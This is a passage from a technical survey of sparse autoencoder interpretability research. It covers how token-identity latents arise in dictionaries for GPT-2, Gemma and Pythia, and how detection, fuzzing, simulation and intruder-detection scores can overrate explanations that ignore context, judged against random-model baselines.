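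Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether latents distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank". They used 407 nouns and verbs in sentences that people had tagged by meaning. For each word, they took the latents that were active in more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one of two meanings. They called a latent sense-blind if it was active for both and its average activation differed by less than 0.5 standard deviations. The sense-blind share of active latents in two GPT-2 dictionaries was:

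| Layer | About 32,000 latents | About 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The share falls until layer 8 and then rises again. In Pythia-410M it ranges from 19 to 36 percent.

These percentages describe the latents active on a typical ambiguous word (about 34 latents at layer 0 of the smaller dictionary), not the whole dictionary, so they don't measure prevalence as defined here. They also include latents that don't identify any word. For example, Ait Hou and Hwa single out one that is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They interpret it as encoding word form, but it is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, far too many for a latent that identifies a token.

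Chance biases the figures in the other direction. With about ten sentences per meaning, a latent that ignores meaning would still show a difference above 0.5 roughly a quarter of the time.

The decoder test shows a similar rise near the end of Gemma-2-9B, with 157 latents at layer 4, 42 at layers 25 and 26, and 141 at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the count falls from 328 at layer 1 to one at the last layer. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output, while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate tables. Late in Gemma, a decoder direction close to the embedding of "papers" may push the model to predict "papers" next rather than record that the current token is "papers".

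Latents that researchers select for a purpose can be far more token-dependent than average. Among the latents that Ma and colleagues selected for their link to reasoning traces, between 30 and 78 of every 100 were highly token-dependent, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The number did not decline steadily with depth. For Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems, it was 41 at layer 17, 30 at layer 22 and 41 at layer 27. Reasoning traces contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so these figures are not a reliable estimate for a whole dictionary.

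### The effect of width

In GPT-2, wider dictionaries have a larger share of token-identity latents, at least over the range of widths tested. Cho and colleagues find that the share, by their measure, rises from 0.8 percent at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48 percent at 32, roughly as the 0.3 power of width. They call this growth sublinear, which is true of the share, but the number of token-identity latents grows faster than the dictionary. A dictionary eight times as wide has about 15 times as many.

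Dooms and Wilhelm show how this happens by applying their lone-token test to dictionaries of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2. Small dictionaries have too few latents for any to respond to only a few tokens. Medium ones have many latents that each respond to several tokens, and in the largest ones latents respond to specific tokens. A latent for "weeks", "months" and "years" can split into three, just as "Lily" split off from the latent for female words in the children's-story model and got a separate latent.

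The figures in the table from Ait Hou and Hwa hardly change when width increases fourfold, which shows that the extra width does little to separate the meanings of a word. This is consistent with the other results, because a latent for several ambiguous words and a latent for "bank" alone can both be sense-blind.

The share of single-token latents can't keep rising forever as dictionaries get wider, because the vocabulary is finite. One latent for every item in GPT-2's vocabulary would fill 38 percent of a dictionary with 131,072 latents, but only 5 percent of one with a million. Once every token has a latent, the share should fall as width increases, unless the dictionary learns several latents for the same token. Comparing scores between widths therefore requires measuring prevalence at each width.

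### Why dictionaries learn so many

Training minimizes the average loss over tokens, so frequent tokens count for more. If token $t$ makes up a share $r_t$ of the text, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_t r_t\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L} \mid t].$$

A latent that reduces the loss by $\Delta$ at every occurrence of token $t$ lowers the average loss by $r_t\Delta$, where $r_t$ is the fraction of positions where $t$ occurs. For example, if a token occurs once in 1,000 positions and its latent reduces the loss by 1 each time, the average loss falls by 0.001. A latent for a contextual pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions would have to reduce the loss by 100 each time to lower the average by the same amount.

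Dooms and Wilhelm find that some short token sequences occur in text millions of times more often than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. In Bloom's dictionaries for layers 5, 8 and 11, single tokens that occur more often have lower reconstruction error and need fewer active latents. Rarer tokens tend to share a latent with others of similar meaning.

Cho and colleagues find that only 5.7 percent of their token-identity latents at layer 0 of GPT-2 are for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, while 66.5 percent are for tokens ranked from 1,000 to 10,000. This seems to conflict with this account, but most of the difference comes from group size, since the second group contains nine times as many tokens. Cho and colleagues suggest instead that the model handles very common function words through context. Per 100 vocabulary items, there are about 1.9 latents for the most frequent tokens, 2.4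 for the second group and 0.2 for the rest. The most frequent tokens therefore have slightly fewer latents per token than the second group, but both groups have around ten times as many as rare tokens do.

Frequency matters partly because context leaves many activations recognizable. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activation at the last position of 38,000 prompts with those each vocabulary item produces alone. More than 20 percent of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a variant differing only in case or spacing. This held at every layer they tested, even in a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 items. The other activations were closer to a different token, so the last token is far from a complete description. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activation well.

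Ait Hou and Hwa found the same persistence in MLP neurons. They compared sentence pairs that share a word with different meanings to pairs that use different words with the same meaning. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, sharing the word made activations more similar than sharing the meaning did. They expressed the difference as a fraction of the gap in similarity between unrelated words and the same word with the same meaning. This fraction is above zero in every layer of every model, though in GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

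Sparsity adds a further pressure towards token identity. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which an activation combines a fixed cue, such as the token "wait", with content that varies from one passage to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. They assume that the dictionary already contains all $k$ directions, at right angles to one another. The usual penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of activations then shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. The expected squared length that survives from the varying part is at most

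$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, a typical coefficient is 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and the dictionary keeps at most 5.4 percent of that part's squared length. With 400 directions, it keeps less than 0.01 percent. The dictionary therefore records the token and loses most of the context, even though both parts of the activation were equally large and the dictionary had a direction for every component.

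The result concerns a dictionary that is already complete, so it doesn't predict how many token-identity latents training will produce. Measuring prevalence at different levels of sparsity would help test the idea. Cho and colleagues counted between 169 and 180 token-identity latents in each of four TopK dictionaries, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 active latents, at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. But they used the decoder test, which can count at most 184 at that width, so the counts would be similar whether or not sparsity had an effect.

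## How detection, fuzzing and simulation scoring treat them

Token-identity latents raise an average score only if they score higher than other latents, and whether they do depends on the test. Two invented latents illustrate what each test rewards. One is active on every "papers", and its explanation, "the word 'papers'", is complete. The other is active on "bank" only where the word means the side of a river, but its explanation, "the word 'bank'", leaves out that context. A good test should give the "bank" explanation a clearly lower score.

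Suppose that "bank" is one token in 10,000, that half of its uses are about rivers, and that the scorer applies each explanation without mistakes. The scores below are illustrations that follow from these assumptions, not measurements:

| Test | Passages without activation | "papers" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Random | 100% | 99.9% |
| Detection | Contain the latent's usual word | None exist | 50% |
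| Fuzzing | Random, with random tokens marked | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Fuzzing | Contain the usual word, which is marked | None exist | 50% |
| Simulation | Random, added to the strongest passages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simulation | All uses of the word, as in ordinary text | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection | One, with random tokens marked | 100% | 100% |

Only the tests that include inactive uses of "bank" tell the two explanations apart.

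### Detection

In detection, the scorer judges whole, unmarked passages. Paulo and colleagues show it five shuffled passages at a time, and it returns a list of ones and zeros. When they compared settings, they used 100 passages that activated each latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that did not.

When a scorer has to identify which of 100 passages activate the "papers" latent, and half of them do, it gets all 100 right by checking for the word "papers". Each passage is 32 tokens long. Every activating passage contains the word, and none of the others can, because the word would have activated the latent.

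For "bank", the scorer also classifies the 50 activating passages correctly. The 50 random passages contain 1,600 tokens, so on average they include 0.08 uses of "bank" in the financial sense. The scorer therefore makes about one mistake in every twelve such tests, and its average score is 99.9 percent. But in ordinary text, half of the passages it flags would be false positives.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a latent is active on a token in general or only in a specific context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them. They expect scores that rely heavily on activating passages to become less precise as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

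The problem is smaller for common words. Suppose a latent is active on only a few special uses of a word that makes up 1 percent of tokens. About 28 percent of random 32-token passages contain that word, so an explanation that names only the word would score about 86 percent. Detection with random negatives can therefore reveal that an explanation is too broad when the word is as common as "is", but rarely when it is as uncommon as "bank".

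### How SAEBench samples its passages

The *SAEBench* score is a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes the sampling in detail. For each latent, the pipeline collects

- 12 windows of text around the latent's highest activations,
- 7 windows that it samples in proportion to activation, after excluding values as high as those in the first group, and
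- 10 random windows.

The explainer sees ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones. The scorer gets the remaining two of each kind and the ten random windows. A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1 percent of its maximum anywhere in the window.

Each mistake on these 14 windows lowers the score by 7.1 points, but "bank" would rarely cause one. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the window length as 21 tokens, so the ten random windows contain 210 tokens. They would include "bank" in the financial sense for about one latent in 95, which would lower the average score by less than 0.1 points. The pipeline never searches for windows that contain a latent's usual word but don't activate the latent.

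The mix of windows can also differ between papers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a scoring set of two top windows, ten weighted ones and two random ones, although it describes its prompts as following the *SAEBench* defaults. If this is how the test ran, a scorer that answered "active" every time would get 86 percent, compared with 29 percent under the standard mix, as long as no random window activated the latent. With only two random windows, an explanation that is too broad loses very little accuracy.

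### Same-token negatives

The same-token negatives for "bank" are passages that use the word in the financial sense. With 50 of them in place of the random passages, the scorer answers "active" to all 100 and gets 50 percent. If only a share $h$ of the negatives contain the token, an explanation that names the token and nothing else scores

$$1 - \frac{h}{2}.$$

If 10 of the 50 negatives contained the same token, an explanation that named only the word "bank" would score 90 percent. The explanation "'bank' in the sense of a riverside" would score close to 100 percent with either random or same-token negatives. With random negatives, an explainer that identifies the context therefore scores almost no higher than one that identifies only the word.

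These passages are usually easy to find in text that the pipeline has already processed. In 10 million tokens, "bank" would occur about 1,000 times, and about 500 of those uses would not activate the latent. A token that occurs once in a million would appear only ten times. The latent has to be inactive throughout the passage, because in detection any activation makes the passage a positive.

A perfect token-identity latent fires on every occurrence of its token, so it has no same-token negatives. The pipeline should record that none exist instead of assigning a score. A score of 100 percent would credit the explanation "papers" for something that was never tested, and a score of 50 percent would penalize a correct explanation.

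Paulo and colleagues suggest finding harder negatives by taking passages that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. They cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish such latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones, plus up to 50 inactive examples in which a latent with a similar decoder direction is active. It reports results separately for the random and the harder negatives, which shows how much an explanation's score depends on the easier ones.

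Negatives from similar latents do not always contain the same token. The nearest neighbour of the "bank" latent might be active on "bank" in the financial sense, and its examples would then test whether the explanation captures context. But if the neighbour is active on "shore", the explanation "the word 'bank'" is still enough to reject every negative. Choosing negatives that contain the same token is a safer way to test for context.

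Same-token negatives can also understate how good an explanation is. If a latent is active on 98 percent of the uses of "stop", "the word 'stop'" explains it well, but the explanation scores 50 percent when all the negatives come from the other 2 percent. The score should therefore appear next to the share of the token's occurrences that activate the latent.

### Fuzzing and the choice of marks

Fuzzing adds marks to tokens in the passages. The marks are on active tokens in activating passages and usually on randomly chosen tokens in the negatives. Under the prompt from Paulo and colleagues, an example is correct only if every marked token fits the explanation.

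The marks in fuzzing test whether an explanation identifies the right token. Suppose the explainer described the "papers" latent as "the word 'journal'" because many of the passages it saw contained both words. In detection, the scorer would still accept each passage that contains "journal", but in fuzzing it would see a mark on "papers" and reject the passage.

But marks also mean that the scorer doesn't have to find the active token itself. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for web addresses with query parameters that scores 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. In simulation, the scorer has to predict which parts of an address are active, while in fuzzing it only has to tell a marked address from marked text that is probably not an address, which is easy.

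Random marks make the test easy for "bank" too. A negative that is about money and contains "bank" exposes the faulty explanation only if the mark lands on that word. With one mark per passage, this would happen about once in 20,000 negatives. The test is still easy when the word is common. For the word that makes up one token in 100, the explanation that scores 86 percent on detection would score 99.5 percent on fuzzing.

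A latent in Gemma-2-9B shows this difference between the tests. It is active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax", and the explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This explanation scores 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where the scorer wrongly accepts other passages with "is" or a similar verb. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the explanation is specific about the tokens but too vague about the context.

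They recommend running both tests, since a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests an explanation that covers the tokens but not the context. This check works for "is" but would fail for "bank", which scores almost 100 percent on both. To fix fuzzing, the pipeline would have to use negative passages that contain the same token and also mark "bank" in them, because a mark on any other word still gives the scorer an easy reason to reject the passage.

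A scorer can also use the number and position of the marks to tell activating passages from negatives. Chen studied fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 latents of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionary at layer 8. Each run has 20 activating passages (positives) and 5 negatives. In positives, the pipeline marks tokens with at least 30 percent of the passage's highest activation. In each negative, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average positive, rounded up. Negatives therefore have 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9. Chen's rule ignores the explanation and the text, and classifies a passage as positive unless it has the number of marks that the run uses for negatives. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, is 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs.

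The rule requires the number of marks in the negatives. A version that uses only the marks in a run scored 0.902 on another 500 latents, still above the language models' 0.844. Chen also found a clue in passages built with delphi's method, where delphi is the current version of the pipeline from Paulo and colleagues. Each negative has a mark at the same position, and a rule based on that position alone scores 0.978.

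Latents for single words should be especially exposed to such clues, since their positives often have exactly one mark. In one stored run, every positive has one mark and every negative has two, so counting the marks gets all 25 answers right.

However, there is little evidence that these clues raise real scores. When Chen gave the negatives the same pattern of marks as the positives, the counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance. The average score from Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001, and the score from Gemma-3-27B rose by 0.028. So the scorers probably rely mostly on the marked words. Matching the marks doesn't change which words those are, so "bank" would still score almost 100 percent. Chen notes that fuzzing was also the least stable test when van der Ben and colleagues varied the pipeline's settings.

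### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation for neurons, and researchers later applied it to dictionaries. If $a_j$ is the real activation at token $j$, $\hat a_j$ is the scorer's prediction, and bars denote averages over all the tokens in the test, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(\hat a_j - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\hat a_j - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

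Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number doesn't change $r$, so the scorer can predict 1 for "active" and 0 for "inactive" and still do well.

Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains "papers" four times, with activations of 4, 5, 4 and 5. A prediction of 1 at each "papers" and 0 elsewhere gives

$$r = \frac{17.28}{\sqrt{78.76 \times 3.84}} \approx 0.99 .$$

The small loss comes from ignoring the difference between 4 and 5. Now suppose the text contains "bank" eight times, and the latent has the same four activations on the uses about rivers. The explanation leads the scorer to predict 1 at all eight, and

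$$r = \frac{16.56}{\sqrt{78.76 \times 7.36}} \approx 0.69 .$$

If a word is rare and the latent is equally strong whenever it is active, $r$ is roughly the square root of the share of the word's uses that activate the latent. If one use in ten activates it, the score is about 0.32. Simulation on ordinary text is therefore a demanding test of whether an explanation captures context.

But researchers seldom run it on enough ordinary text, because it is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost of testing 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters as the scorer:

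| Test | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The usual way to save money is to test on a few of the strongest passages and a few random ones, but this hides the penalty for "bank". The strongest passages are about rivers, so the latent is nearly always active on "bank" there. Five random passages of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, and about 97 percent of such samples don't contain "bank". Without inactive uses of "bank" in the test, the score returns to about 0.99.

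Chen splits the correlation into a part from differences between passages and a part from differences within them:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} .$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's own average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A scorer that predicted each passage's average activation for every token in it would score exactly $\eta$. In a sample of 400 neurons that Bills and colleagues had scored with GPT-4, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored only 0.160 on average. A high score on such data may therefore come largely from recognising the right passages.

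The split is useful for finding explanations that describe a topic. Suppose the explainer calls the "papers" latent "academic publishing", and the scorer predicts activity on every token of each passage about that topic. If five of ten 32-token passages are about publishing, and only those five contain "papers", once each, detection gives 100 percent but simulation gives only 0.13, all of it from differences between passages. But the split wouldn't expose the "bank" explanation, because the predictions within the river passages are right, which makes $r_w$ high as well.

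The way a pipeline cuts its passages also affects scores, and again latents for single words are the most affected. The activating passages in the Neuronpedia runs are 17 tokens long, and 91.3 percent of them have their highest activation on the ninth token. Predicting activity only at the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732. For a "papers" latent that is active once in each of 20 passages, always at the centre and at equal strength, and inactive in 5 others, this prediction would score 0.89 without any explanation. In Chen's test, cutting passages at random points reduced the correlation for the centre position to 0.003.

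As with the marks, a clue in the data may not affect the scorer. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Centring the passages made almost no difference to Jev's scores, but cutting the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised their average by 0.084. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

### The token baseline

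Bills and colleagues also compared explanations with a token lookup table, a token baseline that predicts each activation from the unit's average on that token. It uses no explainer or scorer, so the result shows how well the current token alone predicts activations. Dan Mossing, who ran these experiments, found many non-trivial neurons, including some for similes, by comparing neurons with token baselines.

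On the 100-token examples, the table scores 0.99 for "papers" and 0.69 for "bank", the same as the two explanations. For "bank" it predicts half the usual strength at every use, which gives the same correlation as predicting 1. Neither explanation gives the scorer any information that the table lacks. If the sample omits the uses of "bank" where the latent is inactive, the explanation's score alone gives a reader no reason to suspect a problem, but the comparison still shows that the explanation adds nothing, because it and the table both score about 0.99.

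The table can also be scored on detection and fuzzing. Its prediction for a passage can be the highest of the tokens' averages for detection, and the mean of the marked tokens' averages for fuzzing. Ranking the passages by these values avoids choosing a cut-off. When the negative passages contain the latent's usual word and that word is marked, the table scores at chance for any latent that is active on just one word, so an explanation that scores well above 50 percent must include something about the context.

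If all the negatives are random, the baseline table already scores almost 100 percent, so even the explanation "'bank' in the sense of a riverside" can't do noticeably better. A small margin over the table can mean that the latent responds to a single token regardless of context, that the explanation misses the context, or that the test had no passages in which context mattered. Telling these cases apart requires same-token negatives.

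A second version of the baseline gives the scorer the explanation "the word X", where X is the latent's most frequent active token. Unlike the table, this version includes the scorer's mistakes, so it is a fairer comparison for an explanation that the same model scores. It requires one more scoring run per latent.

Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. The rules in that study use only the marks, the positions and the order of the passages. A token baseline also uses the words themselves, which matter most for token-identity latents.

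### Intruder detection

Intruder detection scores a latent without using an explanation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applies it to four dictionaries for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. The scorer receives five passages. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, because they come from the same tenth of its activation distribution. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The scorer must identify the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

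Active tokens are marked in the four activating passages. The intruder passage has random tokens marked, as many as the other four have on average, rounded down. For the "papers" latent, the scorer is given four passages with a mark on "papers" and one with a mark on something else. It can solve the task by comparing strings, without understanding any of the passages. Removing the marks would not help much, since "papers" would still appear only in the four activating passages.

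The "bank" latent gets the same perfect score for the same reason, although it does depend on context and a language model could easily recognise that. The test would measure this dependence if the intruder were a passage about money with "bank" marked, though no equivalent intruder exists for "papers". With the "bank" intruder, all five passages would have the same marked word, so the scorer could find the intruder only by its meaning.

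Intruder detection doesn't use an explainer, so a token-identity latent can't lose points because of a bad description. This makes the test more favourable to such latents than tests that use explanations.

### When the explainer misses the token

The invented "papers" latent has a perfect explanation, but real latents often don't. In the Pythia-6.9b examples that Heap and colleagues print, the explainer correctly linked one latent to the word "papers", even though one of its strongest passages is about abrasive papers. Another latent has "tasks" as the active token in all three of its strongest passages, but the explainer described it as nouns that mostly refer to "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". It described a latent whose top token is "Stark" as nouns for people or entities with authority, and one whose top token is "lat" as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives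 in various contexts.

Heap and colleagues also give fuzzing scores for another set of latents. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. The following latents all come from versions of the model with random weights:

| Token in the printed passages | Explanation, shortened | Token entropy as printed | Fuzzing score |
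|---|---|---|---|
| "&" | The ampersand as a conjunction | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| "record" | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| "vegetables" | The word "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.960 |
| "hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| "IFT", as in "GIFT" | Quantities, measurements or percentages | 0.060 | 0.766 |
| "blind" | Various nouns, often about medicine or commerce | 0.151 | 0.665 |
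| "cou", as in "couple" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.047 | 0.946 |

When the explanation names the token, the score is close to 1. The "Blind" and "IFT" latents are nearly as specific, but their explanations are vague or wrong, and they score far lower. An average over token-identity latents therefore depends on the explainer as well as on the latents. These hand-picked cases do not show how often explainers fail. As a rough indication, Cho and colleagues checked explanations on Neuronpedia and found that 36 percent of those for their single-token latents did not contain the top token.

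The "cou" latent's score of 0.946 is harder to account for, because its explanation has nothing to do with the printed passages, which include "Parcourez" and "couple". Perhaps the latent is also active on words of thanks in passages that Heap and colleagues don't print, or the scorer picked up on the marks. Whatever the reason, a high score does not guarantee that the explanation is right.

When an explanation fails to name the latent's token, the effect on the score depends on the test. Suppose a latent is active only on "tasks" but is explained as "words for responsibilities". In fuzzing with random marks, the score barely drops, because "tasks" fits the description and a random word usually doesn't. In detection, the scorer will wrongly accept some random passages about duties or jobs. In simulation, the scorer will also predict activity on "duty" and "job". If those words together are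 as frequent in the test as "tasks", the score falls to about 0.69, as it did for "bank". The latent is as simple as it could be, so the lower score reflects only the faulty explanation.

One likely cause is the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that is active on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described a buffer that separates or protects things, and this explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole activation distribution, it listed the different words, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The strongest examples happened to share a meaning, so they didn't show that the latent responds to a string of letters.

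The instructions may also contribute. In their prompt, van der Ben and colleagues ask which "concept, pattern, or behavior" a latent detects, and only then tell the explainer to mention token-level patterns if relevant. An explainer prompted for a concept may find one in any set of passages that share a word. One could test this by running the same latents with a prompt that has the explainer first check whether a single token accounts for the examples.

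Better explainers could therefore increase the effect of token-identity latents on the average score. If an explainer always named the token, the scores of latents such as "blind" and "IFT" would rise towards those of "record" and "vegetables", and the dictionary's average would rise even though its latents had not changed.

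## Comparing scores with random and frozen baselines

If token-identity latents are enough to produce a high average score, a dictionary for an untrained language model should get one too, since its activations still carry token identity. Heap and colleagues compared scores for dictionaries of trained and random versions of the same models. Korznikov and colleagues kept the model trained but fixed parts of the dictionary at random values. In both experiments, some baselines scored about as high as the ordinary dictionaries, but token identity is a good explanation only for the first result.

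### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained dictionaries on the residual stream of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a re-randomized model, with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, including the embeddings;
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings;
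- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before any training;
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

The noise in the re-randomized models has the same mean and variance as the weights it replaces. On measures such as the total size of the latent activations, these models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the scale of the weights changes a lot during training.

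All the dictionaries were TopK, with 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The smallest models had a dictionary for every layer, and the largest had one for every fourth layer. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per dictionary, mainly by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model and its random versions had overlapping results, while the control was near chance. Detection gave similar results.

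Heap and colleagues show the averages for each layer only in graphs, but they give exact figures for 80 individual latents of Pythia-6.9B, 16 from each version. Each average in the table below covers eight of those latents. Entropy means token entropy, on the rescaled range they seem to use. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Version | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 |
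|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, all weights | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random versions average 0.84 to 0.87. But the trained model scores higher than the random versions in the early layers and lower in the later ones, where its latents are much less tied to single tokens. With only eight trained latents in each group, chance could account for part of these differences. If the pattern is real, someone choosing between dictionaries for a late layer by average score would prefer the one for a random model.

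### What the control rules out

In the control, "papers" has a different random embedding at every occurrence, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. No dictionary could have a latent for "papers" or for academic publishing. The control's low score therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of token identity.

The control does show that the pipeline gives low scores when there is no pattern to find. The explainer still wrote fluent descriptions of the control's latents, such as "prepositions and articles" that bind phrases together, but the scorer could not use them to predict activations. If clues in the number and position of the marks had produced the high scores for random models, they should have raised the control's scores too.

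The fully re-randomized model provides a more specific comparison. Its embeddings are also random, but each token keeps the same one throughout. None of its weights are trained, so any information its activations carry about the text comes from these fixed embeddings and the random layers above them. In the sample of 16 latents, its average score was 0.87, compared with 0.49 for the control. Keeping the trained embeddings, in which related words can have similar vectors, made almost no difference to the score.

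### Entropy by layer and by latent

Token entropy separates the trained model from the random ones where the average score does not. It rises with depth in the trained model but stays low at every layer in the random versions, usually below both the trained model and the control. Attention in the random layers does mix in information from earlier tokens, but the dictionaries still learn latents for one or a few tokens.

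Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against score for each latent in Pythia-6.9B. In the random versions, latents with higher entropy tend to have lower scores. This is probably because random models don't group tokens by meaning, so a latent can activate on several unrelated tokens, which makes it hard to describe. Only three of the 48 random-model latents with published figures have an entropy above 0.2, and they score 0.62, 0.66 and 0.80.

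Entropy and score are less strongly related in the trained model than in the random models, because some of its latents are high in both. One latent in layer 16, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96, activates on house numbers in European addresses. An explanation of this latent has to describe more than a token, because "5" is a house number only in the right context. Another latent, in layer 20, activates on the surnames of actors such as Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Across the individual latents with published figures, a 0.1 increase in entropy goes with a drop in score of about 0.09 for the random models and 0.03 for the trained one.

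High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. In the later layers, the trained model and the control both average 0.52, but the control's latents are active on unrelated words. The two measures therefore have to be read together:

- A low-entropy latent with a high score is probably a token-identity latent with a good explanation.
- A high-entropy latent with a high score responds to something that several tokens share, although this may be only a fixed group of words.
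- A high-entropy latent with a low score may be meaningless, or may have a meaning that the explainer missed.

### How far the result extends

With 100 latents per dictionary, small differences in average score are hard to detect. Individual scores in the published sample have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.03. Results described as "overlapping" could therefore differ by a few hundredths. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, and they used one model family, one text collection and one explainer.

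The test also favours the random models, because fuzzing with random marks rarely tests for context. Same-token negatives would greatly change the comparison, because many latents in the random models would have no such negatives.

The dictionaries are a less likely source of the result. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar findings for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Dictionaries for Pythia-1B trained on only a million tokens had slightly lower scores in the earliest layers and much lower scores in later layers, so severe undertraining does lower scores. But scores hardly changed when Heap and colleagues cut the expansion factor to 2 and the number of active latents to 4, although reconstruction became much worse.

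Model size matters more. Heap and colleagues report that the random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, and that the gap to the trained model narrowed as models grew. They suggest that latents become more specific in larger dictionaries. This is plausible because an expansion factor of 64 gives about 33,000 latents in Pythia-70M and 262,000 in Pythia-6.9B, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 items. The small model's dictionary must therefore combine tokens, and a random model provides no sensible way to combine them. However, scores for Pythia-160M stayed stable as the width rose from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, so width is probably not the whole explanation.

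The size effect fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who compared trained and random weights in a one-layer transformer in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each trained weight matrix, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. The resulting dictionary had many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Its other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense of them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

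According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores in the 2023 work did separate the trained model from the random one. Besides model size, at least two differences could explain why:

1. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the activations of MLP neurons, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, where the token's embedding remains a separate term in the sum.
2. The 2023 test was a form of simulation. The scorer predicted activations for 60 passages of nine tokens, half of them from across the latent's whole activation range. A latent that looks clear only at its strongest activations would do worse there than in fuzzing.

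No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The two studies agree that dictionaries for random models contain many single-token latents, but differ on whether the other latents lower the average score noticeably.

### Explanations of a random model can be true

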